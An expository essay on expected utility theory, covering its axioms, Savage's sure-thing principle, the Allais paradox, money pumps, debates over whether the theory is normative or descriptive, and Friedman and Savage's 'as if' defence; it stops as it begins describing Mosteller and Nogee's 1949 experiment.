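# Expected utility theory in economics as a standard of rational choice and as a prediction of behaviour

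## What expected utility theory says

Expected utility theory is a mathematical theory of choice between options whose outcomes are uncertain. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed it in 1738. In the 1940s and 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann, the economist Oskar Morgenstern and the statistician Leonard Savage gave it its modern form by deriving it from axioms. It remains the main model of decisions under risk in much of economics, including finance and game theory, and many philosophers treat it as an account of rational choice.

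A small decision shows how it works. Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, imagines someone wondering whether to buy a lottery ticket for five euros. There are 10,000 tickets, and the holder of the winning one gets a holiday in Greece and the five euros back. Buying therefore has two possible outcomes, the holiday (probability 0.0001) and the loss of five euros (probability 0.9999). An outcome is whatever the person ends up with. A utility is a number attached to an outcome, higher for outcomes the person likes better, and Moscati puts the holiday at 60,000 and the lost five euros at −7. The expected utility of buying is the average of these two numbers, each weighted by its probability:

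EU(buy) = 0.0001 × 60,000 + 0.9999 × (−7) = 6 − 6.9993 ≈ −1

If keeping the five euros has utility 0, then not buying comes out ahead. In general, for an option L that leads to outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ,

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and the theory ranks options by this number. The outcomes need not be sums of money. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book first published in 1954, counts health, the approval of friends and the well-being of other people among the things that may be at stake.

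Even when outcomes are sums of money, utility need not be proportional to the amount. Early writers on probability ranked gambles by their average payoff in cash, but a coin game that Gabriel Cramer described in 1728 shows the flaw in this method. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and collects one écu if this happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds half an écu to the average payoff, so the average is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay an enormous sum to play. Cramer suggested that the value of money to a person might grow only as the square root of the amount.

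The same suggestion can explain why people buy insurance. Suppose a merchant owns 10,000 ducats, of which 7,500 are in a ship at sea, and the ship has a 10 per cent chance of sinking. If utility is the square root of wealth, the uninsured merchant has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95. A policy that costs 900 ducats and covers the whole loss leaves 9,100 ducats for certain, with a utility of about 95.4. The merchant is better off buying it, although the premium is 150 ducats more than the average loss of 750. Savage remarks that, on the older rule, paying such a premium would be as absurd as throwing the money away.

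### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Bernoulli gave no reason for using an average, and critics asked why, for example, the spread of the possible utilities should not count as well. Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered by starting from a person's preferences between options, without assuming any utilities. They then asked what conditions those preferences must meet for the formula to fit them.

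The options in their theory are lotteries. A lottery is any option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, so a surgical operation with known success rates qualifies. Write A ≿ B when the person finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B when the person strictly prefers A, and A ~ B when the person is indifferent. Write pA + (1−p)B for the mixture that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. In a common modern form, close to that of Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, the axioms are these:

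- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A (or both). The person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then for some p strictly between 0 and 1, pA + (1−p)C ~ B. Some mixture of the best and the worst of the three is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: for any A, B and C, and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≿ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

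Continuity can seem too strong, because many people feel that no chance of winning £10 could make up for even a tiny chance of death. Stefánsson points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, even though crossing carries a tiny chance of death.

Expected utility theory depends most on the independence axiom, which is appealing in simple cases. Someone who prefers a week in Rome to a week in Oslo should also prefer a coin toss between Rome and staying at home to a coin toss between Oslo and staying at home. Both tosses carry the same chance of staying at home, so that possibility gives no reason to favour either. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not explicitly include independence in their list of axioms. According to Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, it emerged only gradually, in the work of those who followed them.

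The theory also assumes, often without stating it, that only the final probabilities matter, however many steps produce them. A prize for tossing three heads in a row with a fair coin is worth the same as the same prize for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight, since the chance of winning is one in eight both times. Economists call this assumption the reduction of compound lotteries.

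The representation theorem connects all this to the formula. A person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries A and B,

A ≿ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B)

Showing that the axioms are sufficient is the harder half of the proof, but the idea is short when there are finitely many outcomes. The best outcome, b, has utility 1, and the worst, w, has utility 0. For any outcome x in between, the continuity axiom implies that the person is indifferent between x for certain and a lottery with some probability of b and the remaining probability of w. The utility of x, u(x), is that probability of b. If 200 euros for certain is as good as a 30 per cent chance of b and a 70 per cent chance of w, the utility of 200 euros is 0.3.

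We can now replace each outcome of any lottery with the matching lottery between b and w. Independence implies that the person is indifferent to each replacement, and reduction turns the result into a single lottery between b and w. For example, a lottery with a half chance of an outcome of utility 0.3 and a half chance of one of utility 0.8 becomes a 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55 chance of b, which is the expected utility of the original lottery. Since the axioms also imply that a bigger chance of b is better than a smaller one, the person ranks lotteries by expected utility. Savage gives a full version of the proof and credits it to von Neumann and Morgenstern.

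The values 1 and 0 were chosen arbitrarily. If u fits a person's preferences, so does any function au + c with a greater than zero, and no other function does. Utility therefore has no fixed zero point or unit, like temperature, which can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Doubling Moscati's utilities and adding 10, for example, changes the ticket's expected utility to about 8 and the utility of not buying to 10, so not buying still has the higher utility. "Twice as much utility" thus means nothing on its own. Ratios between differences in utility do stay the same when the scale changes, and some economists took this as a sign that the numbers measure how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. Mongin (1997), in *Expected Utility Theory*, explains that this does not follow, because the axioms concern only which lotteries the person prefers, and a measure of strength would need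 further axioms.

For a similar reason, economists usually say only that the person "can be represented as" maximising expected utility. The utility function is a numerical description of the person's preferences. Stefánsson notes that, under the theory, utility need not correspond to anything the person would recognise.

### Savage's version: acts, states and personal probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known probabilities, as bets on a roulette wheel do. Economists call choices between such lotteries decisions under risk. Most decisions depend on events whose probabilities nobody can look up, such as whether the home side will win on Saturday. Economists call these choices decisions under uncertainty, and Savage extended the theory to them.

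Savage's framework has three ingredients. A state of the world is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant to the decision. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act assigns a consequence to each state. Savage's example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, that may be rotten:

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
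| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

The table contains no probabilities, so Savage derives them from preferences between acts. If the cook would rather receive a prize if the egg is good than the same prize if it is rotten, the cook treats "good" as the more probable state. Savage's seven postulates make such comparisons consistent with one another and fine enough to yield exact numbers. The resulting theorem is stronger than the earlier one. Preferences that satisfy the postulates fit the expected utility formula with exactly one set of probabilities and with a utility function that is unique, as before, except for its origin and unit. Savage calls these probabilities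 personal because two reasonable people may have different ones.

The postulate that matters most for what follows grew out of an idea that Savage named the sure-thing principle. A businessman is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He asks himself whether he would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and finds that he would. He finds that he would also buy if he knew that the Democrat would win. So he should buy now, without knowing who will win. In this form the principle refers to what the person would prefer on learning something, which the formal theory has no terms for, so Savage turned it into a condition on preferences alone, the postulate P2. Suppose that two acts, f and g, have the same consequences in every state outside some event B. Then the choice between them must not depend on what those shared consequences are. Write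 fBh for the act that matches f inside B and h outside it. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), with B as the event, the condition is

fBh ≿ gBh if and only if fBh′ ≿ gBh′

P2 resembles independence, since both require a person to ignore what two options have in common. But independence is about mixing lotteries whose probabilities are given, while P2 is about acts and states and doesn't mention probability. In a history of the Allais paradox, Mongin stresses that the two are not mathematically equivalent, although economists in the early 1950s often treated them as one. To derive independence, Savage first has to prove that the person is indifferent between any two acts that give the same consequences with the same probabilities, whichever states those consequences fall in, and that proof uses other postulates besides P2.

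### The four Allais gambles

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that puts both conditions under strain. Allais stated the prizes in francs. Savage restated the problem in dollars, and also showed how a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets could produce all four gambles:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
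| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

The person chooses between Gambles 1 and 2, and then separately between Gambles 3 and 4. Gamble 1 gives $500,000 for sure. Gamble 2 gives $2.5 million with probability 0.10, $500,000 with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. Gamble 3 gives $500,000 with probability 0.11 and nothing with probability 0.89. Gamble 4 gives $2.5 million with probability 0.10 and nothing with probability 0.90.

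Many people pick Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, as Savage did at first. In the first choice, a guaranteed fortune seems too good to risk, even slightly. In the second, the chances of winning are nearly equal, so the much larger prize looks better.

No utility function fits this pair of choices. Suppose that one did. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 would then mean

u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.89 u($500,000) + 0.01 u($0)

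Taking 0.89 u($500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.01 u($0)

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 would mean

0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($500,000) + 0.89 u($0)

Taking 0.89 u($0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($500,000)

The second line and the last contradict each other. The derivation holds for a utility function of any shape, so no degree of caution about money can make picking 1 and 4 consistent with the theory. Picking 2 and 3 also violates the theory. A very cautious person can pick 1 and 3, and a bolder one 2 and 4, without violating it.

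The ticket table shows the clash with the sure-thing principle. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under Gamble 1 as under Gamble 2, and the same under Gamble 3 as under Gamble 4, so by P2 they should not affect either choice. On the remaining tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4, so anyone who picks Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 should pick Gamble 3 over Gamble 4.

The Allais choices conflict with independence, which can be seen by rewriting the gambles as mixtures. Let L be a lottery that pays $2.5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. Gamble 1 is an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 mixed with an 89 per cent chance of $500,000, and Gamble 2 is an 11 per cent chance of L mixed with the same 89 per cent chance of $500,000. Gambles 3 and 4 are the same two mixtures, but with nothing paid in the 89 per cent part. By independence, both choices depend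 only on whether the person prefers $500,000 or L. This rewriting relies on the reduction of compound lotteries, so someone could, in principle, keep both independence and the Allais choices by giving up reduction.

### Money pumps

Transitivity has its own defence, the money-pump argument. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person who makes it, that is certain to leave that person worse off. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of a job candidate who prefers contract A to contract B, B to C, and C to A. The candidate holds A. A dean offers C in exchange for A and $20, and the candidate accepts. The dean then offers B for C and another $20, then A for B and another $20, and the candidate accepts both times. The candidate now holds A again, is $60 poorer, and still prefers C to A, so the dean can repeat the trades.

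The money pump story supports transitivity only with further assumptions. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, divides the reasoning into two steps, that cyclic preferences leave a person open to exploitation and that being open to exploitation is irrational, and notes that critics have disputed both. For instance, someone who foresaw the whole series of trades might refuse the first. The classic pump also needs a cycle of strict preferences, so it doesn't work on someone who violates transitivity by being indifferent between A and B and between B and C but preferring A to C.

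Von Neumann and Morgenstern, and later Savage, proved that if a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, then some utility function represents them. Savage observed that one can read the axioms as a prediction of how people decide or as a test of consistency for one's own decisions. The proof is the same on either reading. It does not show that people satisfy the axioms or that they ought to, so it cannot settle arguments about whether to accept them.

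## Normative, descriptive and prescriptive claims

Suppose someone picks Gamble 1 over Gamble 2, and then Gamble 4 over Gamble 3. One could conclude that expected utility theory fails to predict what people do, that this person has made a mistake, or that people need help with choices like these. All three can be true at once, but each needs separate evidence.

A descriptive claim is about what people actually choose. "People choose the option with the highest expected utility" is a descriptive claim, and picking 1 and 4 is evidence against it because no utility function fits those choices. One person who picks them refutes the claim that everybody always maximises expected utility. The weaker claim that the theory predicts most choices well enough to be useful is consistent with one counterexample, so an opponent would have to show that people often choose this way.

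A normative claim is about what a rational agent would or ought to choose, such as "A rational person's preferences satisfy independence." Someone who picks 1 and 4 does not refute this claim, because that person may be irrational. A good reason to think that a rational person could pick 1 and 4 would count against it. Such a reason might be that the person understands the gambles and the axiom, has made no slip in reasoning, and still sees nothing to correct. A defender of the axiom would then have to explain what mistake the person made.

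A prescriptive claim recommends a procedure to help real people choose better, given their limits. An example is "Before you choose, cross out the tickets that pay the same under both gambles." This advice fails if people can't follow it or choose worse when they do, which could happen even if the independence axiom were a perfect standard of rationality.

Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988), in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, propose much the same tests. They judge descriptive models by how well they fit observed choices, normative models by whether they offer an acceptable idealisation of rational choice, and prescriptive models by whether they help people decide. Their example is stochastic dominance, the condition that a person should not prefer one lottery to another that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome. People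 sometimes violate this condition. A descriptive theory has to account for the violations, a normative theory should not allow them, and an adviser would look for a way to prevent them.

### "Normative" and "descriptive" around 1950

The normative and descriptive aims are both as old as the subject. According to Moscati, the mathematicians who studied games of chance in the seventeenth century mostly wanted to know what a sensible person should pay to play, but they also checked their answers against the behaviour of merchants and skilled gamblers.

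The economist Jacob Marschak explicitly distinguished the normative claim from the descriptive one. *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility* (Marschak, 1950) set out postulates from which it follows that "the rational man" maximises expected utility. That phrase alone could refer to an ideal or to a simplified picture of an ordinary investor, but Marschak made clear that he meant an ideal in a paper for a symposium that summer, *Why "Should" Statisticians and Businessmen Maximize "Moral Expectation"?* (Marschak, 1951). He explained that "should" has the same meaning as when we ask why a builder should work out the floor area of a room by multiplying its length and width instead of adding them. People often break such rules, and then we say that they are not acting reasonably. Marschak called the choice of rules "a problem in logic, not in psychology", and ended by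 denying any claim that people actually behave this way.

The comparison with arithmetic protects the theory from evidence about behaviour, since a builder who adds length to width doesn't refute multiplication. But it does so only if the axioms are as secure as arithmetic. Marschak defended the crucial axiom, a close relative of independence, mainly by appealing to intuition, as in the Rome and Oslo example. He also answered the worry that one prize might make another more useful. Suppose that 20 per cent of the tickets in each of two urns win a car, and the rest win a country house in one urn and a city house in the other. A car may be more useful in the country, but that gives someone who likes the houses equally no reason to prefer the urn with the country house, because no ticket wins both a car and a house. This argument is persuasive, but the axiom still needs a defence that multiplication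 does not, because Allais could accept all of arithmetic and reject independence.

Historians disagree about when the normative reading took hold. Małecka (2019), in *The normative decision theory in economics*, reports that some of them date a "normative turn" to the mid-1950s, after Allais had presented his gambles at a conference in Paris in 1952. One of these historians, Wade Hands, raises the possibility that the turn was a way to keep the theory after evidence had gone against it as a description. That cannot fully explain the normative reading, because Marschak's symposium paper had already adopted it two years before the Paris conference. The descriptive reading also predates Allais's challenge, since Milton Friedman and Savage used the theory in 1948 to explain how people choose between risks.

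In *Utility Theory*, a survey in a management journal, Fishburn (1968) distinguished "prediction" from "prescription" and noted that the terms matched Marschak's "descriptive" and "normative". The survey presents transitivity both as a prediction about people's preferences and as a rule they are advised to adopt. Fishburn found that psychologists were mostly interested in prediction, statisticians and management scientists in prescription, and economists in both. After nearly two decades of experiments, Fishburn judged most of the theories that psychologists had tested "not notoriously good predictors" of what many people chose.

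In this survey, "prescription" meant both supplying a standard of consistency and helping a decision maker work out preferences between complicated options by building up from easy comparisons. The standard alone is not enough for the second purpose. As Fishburn says, a decision maker can use it to find preferences that conflict, but not to decide which of them to revise. Someone who has picked Gambles 1 and 4 can restore consistency by switching from 4 to 3 or from 1 to 2.

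### Why a third term was wanted

Bell and colleagues used "normative" for analysis of how idealised, super-intelligent people should think and act, and "prescriptive" for analysis of how to help ordinary people, who feel anxiety and regret and can't do intricate calculations. They said they were not trying to change common usage, in which many authors treated the two words as synonyms.

An experiment on medical choices shows why they wanted the distinction. Barbara McNeil and other researchers asked more than 1,100 patients, graduate students and doctors to imagine that they had lung cancer and had to choose between two treatments. Some read that 90 of every 100 people live through treatment A and 38 are alive after five years, while all 100 live through treatment B and 26 are alive after five years. Others read the same outcomes as numbers of deaths. Bell and colleagues report that 37 per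 cent of those who read the survival figures preferred B, compared with 61 per cent of those who read the death figures.

Descriptively, this shows that wording affects choice, which the usual theory leaves out. Normatively, the wording should make no difference, because the information is the same. But that does not settle whether to choose A or B, and a doctor still has to put the figures into words. Giving both versions together was not neutral, because people then chose much as they did when they saw only the deaths. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most people were inclined to change one of their choices but were unsure which.

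An adviser might try to help with a device that Bell and colleagues describe. The client imagines an urn of 100 balls, each with one label for the outcome under A and another for the outcome under B. The labels can be arranged so that they match on 78 of the balls. The client then sets those balls aside and thinks about the other 22.

| Outcome | A, all 100 balls | B, all 100 balls | A, remaining 22 | B, remaining 22 |
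|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies during treatment | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Dies later in the first year | 20 | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| Dies between one and five years | 32 | 53 | 0 | 21 |
| Lives at least five years | 38 | 26 | 12 | 0 |

The adviser simplifies the question further by making A slightly worse and B slightly better. A now has 11 balls for death during treatment and 11 for at least five years of life, while all 22 of B's balls are for death between one and five years. If the client would give up a certain one to five years of life for an even chance of dying during treatment or living at least five years, the client should prefer A on the 22 balls, and therefore in the original problem.

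Setting the matching balls aside applies the sure-thing principle, just as ignoring tickets 12 to 100 does in the Allais gambles. The argument is valid to someone who accepts the principle, but the client may still object. She might ask whether she would learn what was on the other label after drawing a ball, because the comparison would trouble her. In that case the urn has added something that was not part of the choice of treatment. Bell and colleagues think that an adviser has to take such reactions seriously, but admit that it is hard to know what to do about them.

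The prescriptive use of expected utility theory does not depend on the truth of the descriptive claim. Advisers have work because people don't naturally choose in line with the theory. According to Bell and colleagues, people don't already have exact utilities either, so the adviser and the client have to build them, one comparison at a time. Whether this leaves clients better off is a factual question, and Bell and colleagues concede that the evidence was thin. Nobody had taught the method to a random half of a group of decision makers and compared the results of the two halves.

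Fischhoff (2010), in *Judgment and decision making*, still divides the field into normative analysis, descriptive studies and prescriptive interventions, and describes the interventions as bridging the gap between the normative ideal and actual behaviour, which suggests that people should move towards the ideal. Bell and colleagues were less sure, at least about utilities. They thought that when a client's preferences look incoherent, the client may be confused, but the analyst may also have left out something that matters.

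### The senses of "normative"

"Normative" usually has an ethical meaning in the phrase "normative economics", which covers questions such as whether a minimum wage is a good policy. The normative claims of decision theory, by contrast, take a person's aims as given. Someone whose only aim is to ruin a neighbour could satisfy every axiom, and someone who violates the axioms by picking Gambles 1 and 4 has done nothing immoral. The axioms also don't imply that a government should correct that choice. Economists who judge policies by the utilities of the people affected need ethical premises about how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. The axioms can't supply these, because the zero and the unit of each person's utility scale are arbitrary.

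Even within decision theory, economists and philosophers mean several things when they call expected utility theory normative. Małecka collects examples of these meanings and asks whether any of them supports the claim that people ought to follow the theory.

Sometimes they mean that the theory defines rationality as satisfying the axioms, so a person who picks 1 and 4 is by definition not rational. This definition alone doesn't imply that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms, just as a definition of altruism doesn't imply that anyone ought to act altruistically.

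Others mean that the axioms are conditions that preferences ought to meet, which is how the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson write about them. This claim already contains an "ought", so its proponents don't have to derive one. They still have to defend the claim, because repeating it gives no reason to accept it to someone who doubts that preferences ought to satisfy independence.

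Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the theory a normative model of an idealised decision maker. "Idealised" could mean admirable, or it could mean simplified, as when physicists ignore friction without thinking that surfaces ought to be frictionless. Even if the idealised decision maker is admirable, someone with less time and computing power may do better by following other rules. Bell and colleagues give the example of a person searching for a good option. Maximising expected utility, with the costs of the search included, might be ideal but so complicated that the best advice is to stop at the first option that is good enough.

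Finally, a theory can serve as a standard for judging choices, but people can judge the same behaviour by different standards. Małecka cites the psychologists Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans on the Wason selection task, an experiment in which people choose what evidence to look at to test an "if … then" rule. Most people's answers are wrong by the standards of classical logic, but researchers have argued that they are reasonable by those of probability theory or information theory. Before anyone can say that people ought to have answered differently, someone has to show which standard applies.

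### Małecka's argument and some replies

Małecka concludes that none of these senses shows that expected utility theory prescribes behaviour. Either the theory is a philosophical account of what rationality is, which doesn't tell anyone what to do, or it is a tool for people who already have a goal, such as being rational in this sense. But any theory of behaviour, including a theory of altruistic behaviour, can guide someone with the right goal, and nobody calls all such theories normative. Małecka thinks money-pump arguments don't help, because they show that satisfying the axioms has some value for the agent, which is one more practical use. Małecka accepts that theories can be interpreted normatively, but denies that there are normative theories in science.

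She also thinks the label does harm. If researchers treat expected utility as the norm, they look for explanations only when people depart from it. They will ask why so many people pick Gambles 1 and 4, but not why others pick 1 and 3, though the same mental process may produce both choices.

Savage could reply that he offered his axioms to people as a way to check their own decisions. Someone who accepts the sure-thing principle and also picks 1 and 4 has to give up either the principle or those choices. This "ought" comes from the person's own commitments, and the mathematics only shows what those commitments imply. Małecka would count this as a normative use of a theory, and she seems right, but it is more demanding than the altruism comparison suggests. A person who has accepted the axioms can't ignore the result as easily as someone with no wish to be altruistic can ignore a theory of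 altruism. The reply has no force against someone who considers the principle carefully and rejects it.

Hausman and McPherson could deny that there is any gap. They hold that to define rational preference is already to say how one ought, rationally, to prefer. To call a choice irrational is to criticise it, much as calling an argument invalid criticises the argument. I find this plausible as an account of the word "irrational", but if the word implies an "ought", an economist can't simply stipulate that rationality means satisfying the axioms. Allais could agree that people ought to be rational and still deny that rationality requires independence.

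The philosopher R. A. Briggs describes expected utility theory, taken normatively, as a theory of how people should make decisions. In this usage "normative" names the theory's subject, just as "descriptive" does, so the "ought" does not have to be derived from the axioms. Separate arguments have to support the claim that people should decide this way, and those arguments may succeed or fail. Marschak argued that people who maximise expected utility do better in the long run, but his proof assumed that the variance of utility shrinks to zero as the time horizon grows, which he admitted was "hardly plausible". A money-pump argument can do better where it applies, because almost everyone wants to avoid a sure loss. The resulting "ought" depends on that wish, but it still gives most people a reason to act.

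Małecka's argument therefore refutes the view that the theorem, or a definition of rationality, establishes what people ought to do. It does not show that the normative claim is false or meaningless. She accepts that philosophers can argue about how people ought to choose, but objects to presenting the result as a scientific theory.

### Where the lines blur

The three kinds of claim are tested separately, but they are still relevant to one another. The philosopher Francesco Guala argues that decision theorists revised expected utility theory through "normative falsification". They started from a rough idea of rationality, which Allais had spelled out as having consistent ends and using suitable means. They then treated some violations of the theory as counterexamples because the choices seemed rational in that sense. Małecka calls the phrase an oxymoron because, in her view, only empirical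 data can falsify a theory. She may be right about the word, but her objection does not refute Guala's history, and she accepts that ideas about rationality guided the revisions.

Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, likewise think that the Allais choices may refute the theory as a norm as well as a description. They compare expected utility with the rival theories that the choices inspired, and conclude that it is not a universal requirement of rationality. On this approach, when people pick 1 and 4, theorists look for a reason behind the choices, and the normative case depends on how good that reason is rather than on how many people choose this way.

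The distinction also presupposes that behaviour has a goal. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) remark that the distinction is hard to apply to plants and animals. A formula may describe how a plant grows towards the light, but calling some of its growth a mistake requires an assumption about what the growth is for.

Economists most often blur the line between normative and descriptive claims when they use an idealised model as a rough description. Bell and colleagues observe that economists rarely build models of utility maximisers to advise anyone. They know that most people are less coherent than the model assumes, but expect it to be roughly right about the economy as a whole. They reason that if behaviour strayed too far from the model, a few individuals would profit from other people's mistakes, and learning would bring the economy back towards the predicted result. On this argument, the rationality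 of a behaviour is a reason to predict it. That inference depends on a premise about competition and learning, which may hold in some markets and fail elsewhere. Nobody is ready to profit from a person who chooses once between Gambles 1 and 2 and once between Gambles 3 and 4, so the argument gives no reason to expect that person to satisfy independence.

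## Expected utility as a prediction: Friedman's "as if" method

The economist Milton Friedman and Savage made the best-known case for expected utility theory as a prediction of behaviour. In *The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* (1948), they treated the theory as an empirical hypothesis and asked whether it could explain why many people buy insurance, accepting a small certain loss to avoid a risk, but also buy lottery tickets, paying to take one. Savage later offered the axioms mainly as a standard for checking decisions.

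### Insurance and lottery tickets

Earlier economists had thought that the theory could not explain gambling, because they believed that each extra pound adds less to a person's utility than the one before. On that assumption, anyone who maximises expected utility will refuse even a bet at fair odds. Since people do gamble, Alfred Marshall concluded that they don't maximise utility when they choose between risks. *Friedman's Risky Methodology* (Starmer, 2004) quotes Friedman and Savage's reply that Marshall had given up the wrong assumption. People might still maximise expected utility if the utility curve flattens in some places and steepens in others.

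Schilirò (2017), in *Economics versus psychology*, lists the five facts that Friedman and Savage picked for the curve to fit. People prefer a larger certain income to a smaller one. People with low incomes are willing to buy insurance, they are willing to buy lottery tickets, and many are willing to buy both. Finally, lotteries typically have more than one prize.

The first fact means that the curve always rises. To explain insurance, the curve needs a concave stretch at low incomes, where it gets flatter, so that a large loss reduces utility more than in proportion to its size. To explain lottery tickets, it needs a convex stretch at higher incomes, where it gets steeper. The last fact requires a second concave stretch at the top. If the curve kept getting steeper, buyers would always prefer a single prize to two prizes of half the size with the same average payout, and organisers would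 put all the money into one prize.

For a numerical example, suppose that someone has $50,000, of which $30,000 is the value of a house with a 1 per cent chance of burning down. Full insurance costs $400, which is $100 more than the average loss. A lottery ticket costs $10 and gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of $80,000, so its average payout is only $8. The person's utilities are as follows:

| Situation | Wealth | Utility |
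|---|---|---|
| House burns down, no insurance | $20,000 | 0 |
| Insured, losing ticket | $49,590 | 49.59 |
| Insured, no ticket | $49,600 | 49.60 |
| No insurance, no ticket, no fire | $50,000 | 50 |
| Insured, winning ticket | $129,590 | 170 |

EU(neither) = 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 0 = 49.5

EU(insurance only) = 49.6

EU(insurance and ticket) = 0.9999 × 49.59 + 0.0001 × 170 ≈ 49.602

The person does best by buying both, although each loses money on average. An extra $1,000 adds about 1.7 units of utility on average between $20,000 and $49,590, only 1 unit around the person's present wealth, and about 1.5 units on average from there to the winner's $129,590.

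According to Daniel Friedman, Isaac and colleagues (2014), in *Risky Curves*, Milton Friedman and Savage explained the convex part of the utility curve by the value of an income high enough to lift someone into a higher social class. A smaller sum would leave the winner in the same class and so be worth proportionately less. A more modest explanation is that some goods can't be bought in small pieces. *Do consumers gamble to convexify?* reports evidence that some households play the lottery to pay for such purchases, and suggests that this motive may matter for those that struggle to borrow.

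The fit is weak evidence for the theory because Friedman and Savage knew the facts before they drew the curve. They acknowledged that the observations agree with the hypothesis only if the curve has "a rather special shape". If people had bought insurance and never gambled, a simpler curve would have fitted that behaviour.

But the theory requires the same utility curve to fit all of a person's choices, and the 1948 article used this to propose a stricter test. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* gives an example that sets the utility of $500 at 0 and that of $1,000 at 1. Someone who is indifferent between $600 for certain and a 60 per cent chance of $1,000 (otherwise $500) must then have a utility of 0.6 for $600. If the same person is indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 20 per cent chance of $10,000 (otherwise $500), the utility of $10,000 must be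 5. A 12 per cent chance of $10,000 (otherwise $500) then has an expected utility of 0.12 × 5 = 0.6, so the hypothesis is wrong about this person unless they are also indifferent between that gamble and $600 for certain.

### The billiard player and the feather

Friedman and Savage expected readers to object that nobody consults a utility curve or works out an expected utility before insuring a house. They answered that they were claiming only that people facing certain kinds of choice "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utilities". On this view, the hypothesis should be judged only by the accuracy of its predictions, and it does not matter whether people believe that they calculate or whether a psychologist could find any sign of it.

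Their analogy was with an expert billiard player. We could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that the player knows the formulas for the best directions of travel, judges every angle exactly by eye and does the sums instantly. Nobody thinks that experts really do this. We trust the prediction because a player must somehow get much the same results to be an expert.

That last step gives a reason to expect good shots before anyone applies the formula. But most people who buy insurance have had no comparable practice, and nobody has selected them for skill. For them, the analogy shows only that a calculation *could* predict behaviour without describing how people decide.

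Friedman generalised the argument in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He argued that a hypothesis should yield predictions about the class of phenomena it is meant to explain, which economists also call its domain of application. Observation should be able to contradict these predictions, and nobody should have used them in constructing the hypothesis. In his view, one can't test a theory by asking whether its assumptions are realistic. He thought that asking businessmen how they set prices was about as useful as asking people in their eighties how they had lived so long.

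He also argued that good theories are bound to have unrealistic assumptions. A theory is useful when it explains a lot with a little, which means that it leaves out most of the circumstances. If its predictions hold up anyway, those circumstances did not matter for the purpose. (He added that the reverse does not follow, since plenty of theories with unrealistic assumptions are no use at all.)

Friedman's main example was the formula for the distance that a body falls in a vacuum, s = ½gt². It works for a heavy ball dropped from a roof, although the ball falls through air, and it fails badly for a feather. We could not have learned this by measuring the air pressure, which is the same in both cases. We find out where the formula works by trying it. How close the prediction has to be depends on what it is for, how well other theories do, and how much effort the extra accuracy would take.

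A failed prediction counts against expected utility theory only if it falls within the theory's domain. Friedman could have said that the theory is meant for ordinary market decisions, such as buying insurance, and that the Allais gambles, with their imaginary fortunes, lie outside it. This is a legitimate defence, but anyone who uses it can no longer rely on the theory to predict one-off choices with very large stakes. The domain also has to be stated before the results come in, because otherwise a defender could place every failure outside it. Friedman partly accepted this, since he regarded a statement of where a formula works as an essential part of the hypothesis, to be revised with experience.

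### Mosteller and Nogee's dice games

Frederick Mosteller, a statistician at Harvard who had worked with Friedman and Savage during the war, ran the first experimental test with Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology. Moscati found letters from early 1948 in which Mosteller, Friedman and Savage discuss the stakes, the odds and the wording of the instructions. Mosteller and Nogee ran the experiment from February to May 1949 and published it in 1951 as *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*.

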